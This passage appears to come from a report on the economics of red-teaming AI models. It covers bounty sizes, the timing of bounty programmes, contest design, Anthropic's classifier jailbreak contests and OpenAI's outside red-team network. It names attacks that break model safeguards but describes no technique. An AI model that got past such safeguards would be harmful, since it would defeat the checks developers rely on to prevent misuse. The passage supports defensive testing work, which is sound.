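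With a $10,000 reward, an extra break costs about $43,000 if the elasticity is 0.3 and about $16,000 if it is 1.6. If a staff tester can find another serious break for $30,000, the developer should hire the tester at the lower elasticity and raise the bounty at the higher one. Google's results suggest that higher rewards work best when they target the most valuable breaks.

If a bounty opens only at release, attackers can also start looking for flaws as early as bounty hunters do. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model the period after release as a race between criminals and people who report flaws. A bounty makes the reporters more likely to win, which can raise the company's profit. Gal-Or et al. see bounties as an addition to strong internal testing, not a replacement for it. They also warn that AI can add to the work of checking every report, even as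 it speeds up the writing of fixes.

In one model of private bounties, the best number of experts to invite is always smaller than the expected number of attackers. Clymer and colleagues want a diverse group, so that testers try many different kinds of attack. Keeping the group small can conflict with making it diverse, because every extra participant brings new ideas but may lower the others' chance of winning. A developer could pay a few specialists for their time and also hold an open contest. Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which contractors receive a wage plus a bonus for successful attacks, and contest participants earn money only for results.

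Published prize payments show part of what developers spend. Anthropic paid a total of $150,000 in prizes for about 8,400 hours of work in its first two classifier contests. The same hours from professionals at $200 an hour would have cost about $1.7 million. The prize money is also much lower than the full cost of the contests because it excludes staff, computing and grading.

Hours can be equally hard to interpret. CyberScoop reports that some members of OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers work as little as five to ten hours a year. At ten hours each, 100 people would provide 1,000 hours, about a tenth of what a class 3 group could put in. A network like this can supply specialist knowledge on many subjects, but a developer worried about a determined group also needs testers who can work on one model for months.
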